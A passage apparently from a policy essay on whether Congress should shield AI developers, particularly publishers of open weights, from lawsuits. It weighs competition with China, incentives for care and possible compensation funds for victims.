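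The argument from competition with China is stronger for open weights than for closed models. Suits would mainly affect American developers, who might stop releasing weights, and users would turn to Chinese models. Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves people to providers that are harder to oversee, and cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that restrictions do not stop capable models from appearing.

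A shield would remove one reason for American companies to withhold weights, but it would not close the gap in ability. Publishing weights also helps foreign rivals, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that it can save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars. Immunity for anyone who publishes weights would also protect Chinese developers, unless Congress limited it to companies that accept American safety rules. Gomes wants safeguards built into the chips that run the models, with legal liability as one of several further protections, and does not ask for immunity.

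The main argument against a shield is that developers would have less reason to be careful. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that it would shield AI companies from "all accountability under state law" even when criminals used their systems to cause harm. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The memo's claim was disputable because the moratorium's text purported to preserve civil liability, which shows why the exact wording of a shield matters.

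Ball replies that liability is a weak incentive to prevent the worst harms, because managers tend to ignore risks so extreme that no company could pay the damages. That is plausible for a pandemic, and it suggests that governments should regulate such risks directly. It is less convincing for an attack on one hospital, where a company could pay the damages and might take precautions to avoid them.

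Compensation is a separate problem. If the family cannot sue the developer and the police never find the gang, it may receive nothing. Supporters of a shield could answer that tort law compensates few victims anyway, since a family that cannot identify the model gets nothing. Congress has sometimes offered a substitute when it limited liability. In 1986 it created a fund for people injured by vaccines, which pays without proof of carelessness and is financed by a tax on each dose. The nuclear industry has a federally backed insurance scheme, which Ball mentions as a possible model for catastrophic AI risks.

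The RISE Act, SB 3444 and PLCAA all lack a compensation fund. A tax on each copy would raise nothing from weights that people download free, so Congress would have to tax something else, perhaps the computing used to train large models. It would also have to decide whether the fund pays for every attack in which a criminal used AI or only for those in which investigators can identify a published model. Under the second rule, many victims would have the same trouble with evidence as they would in court.
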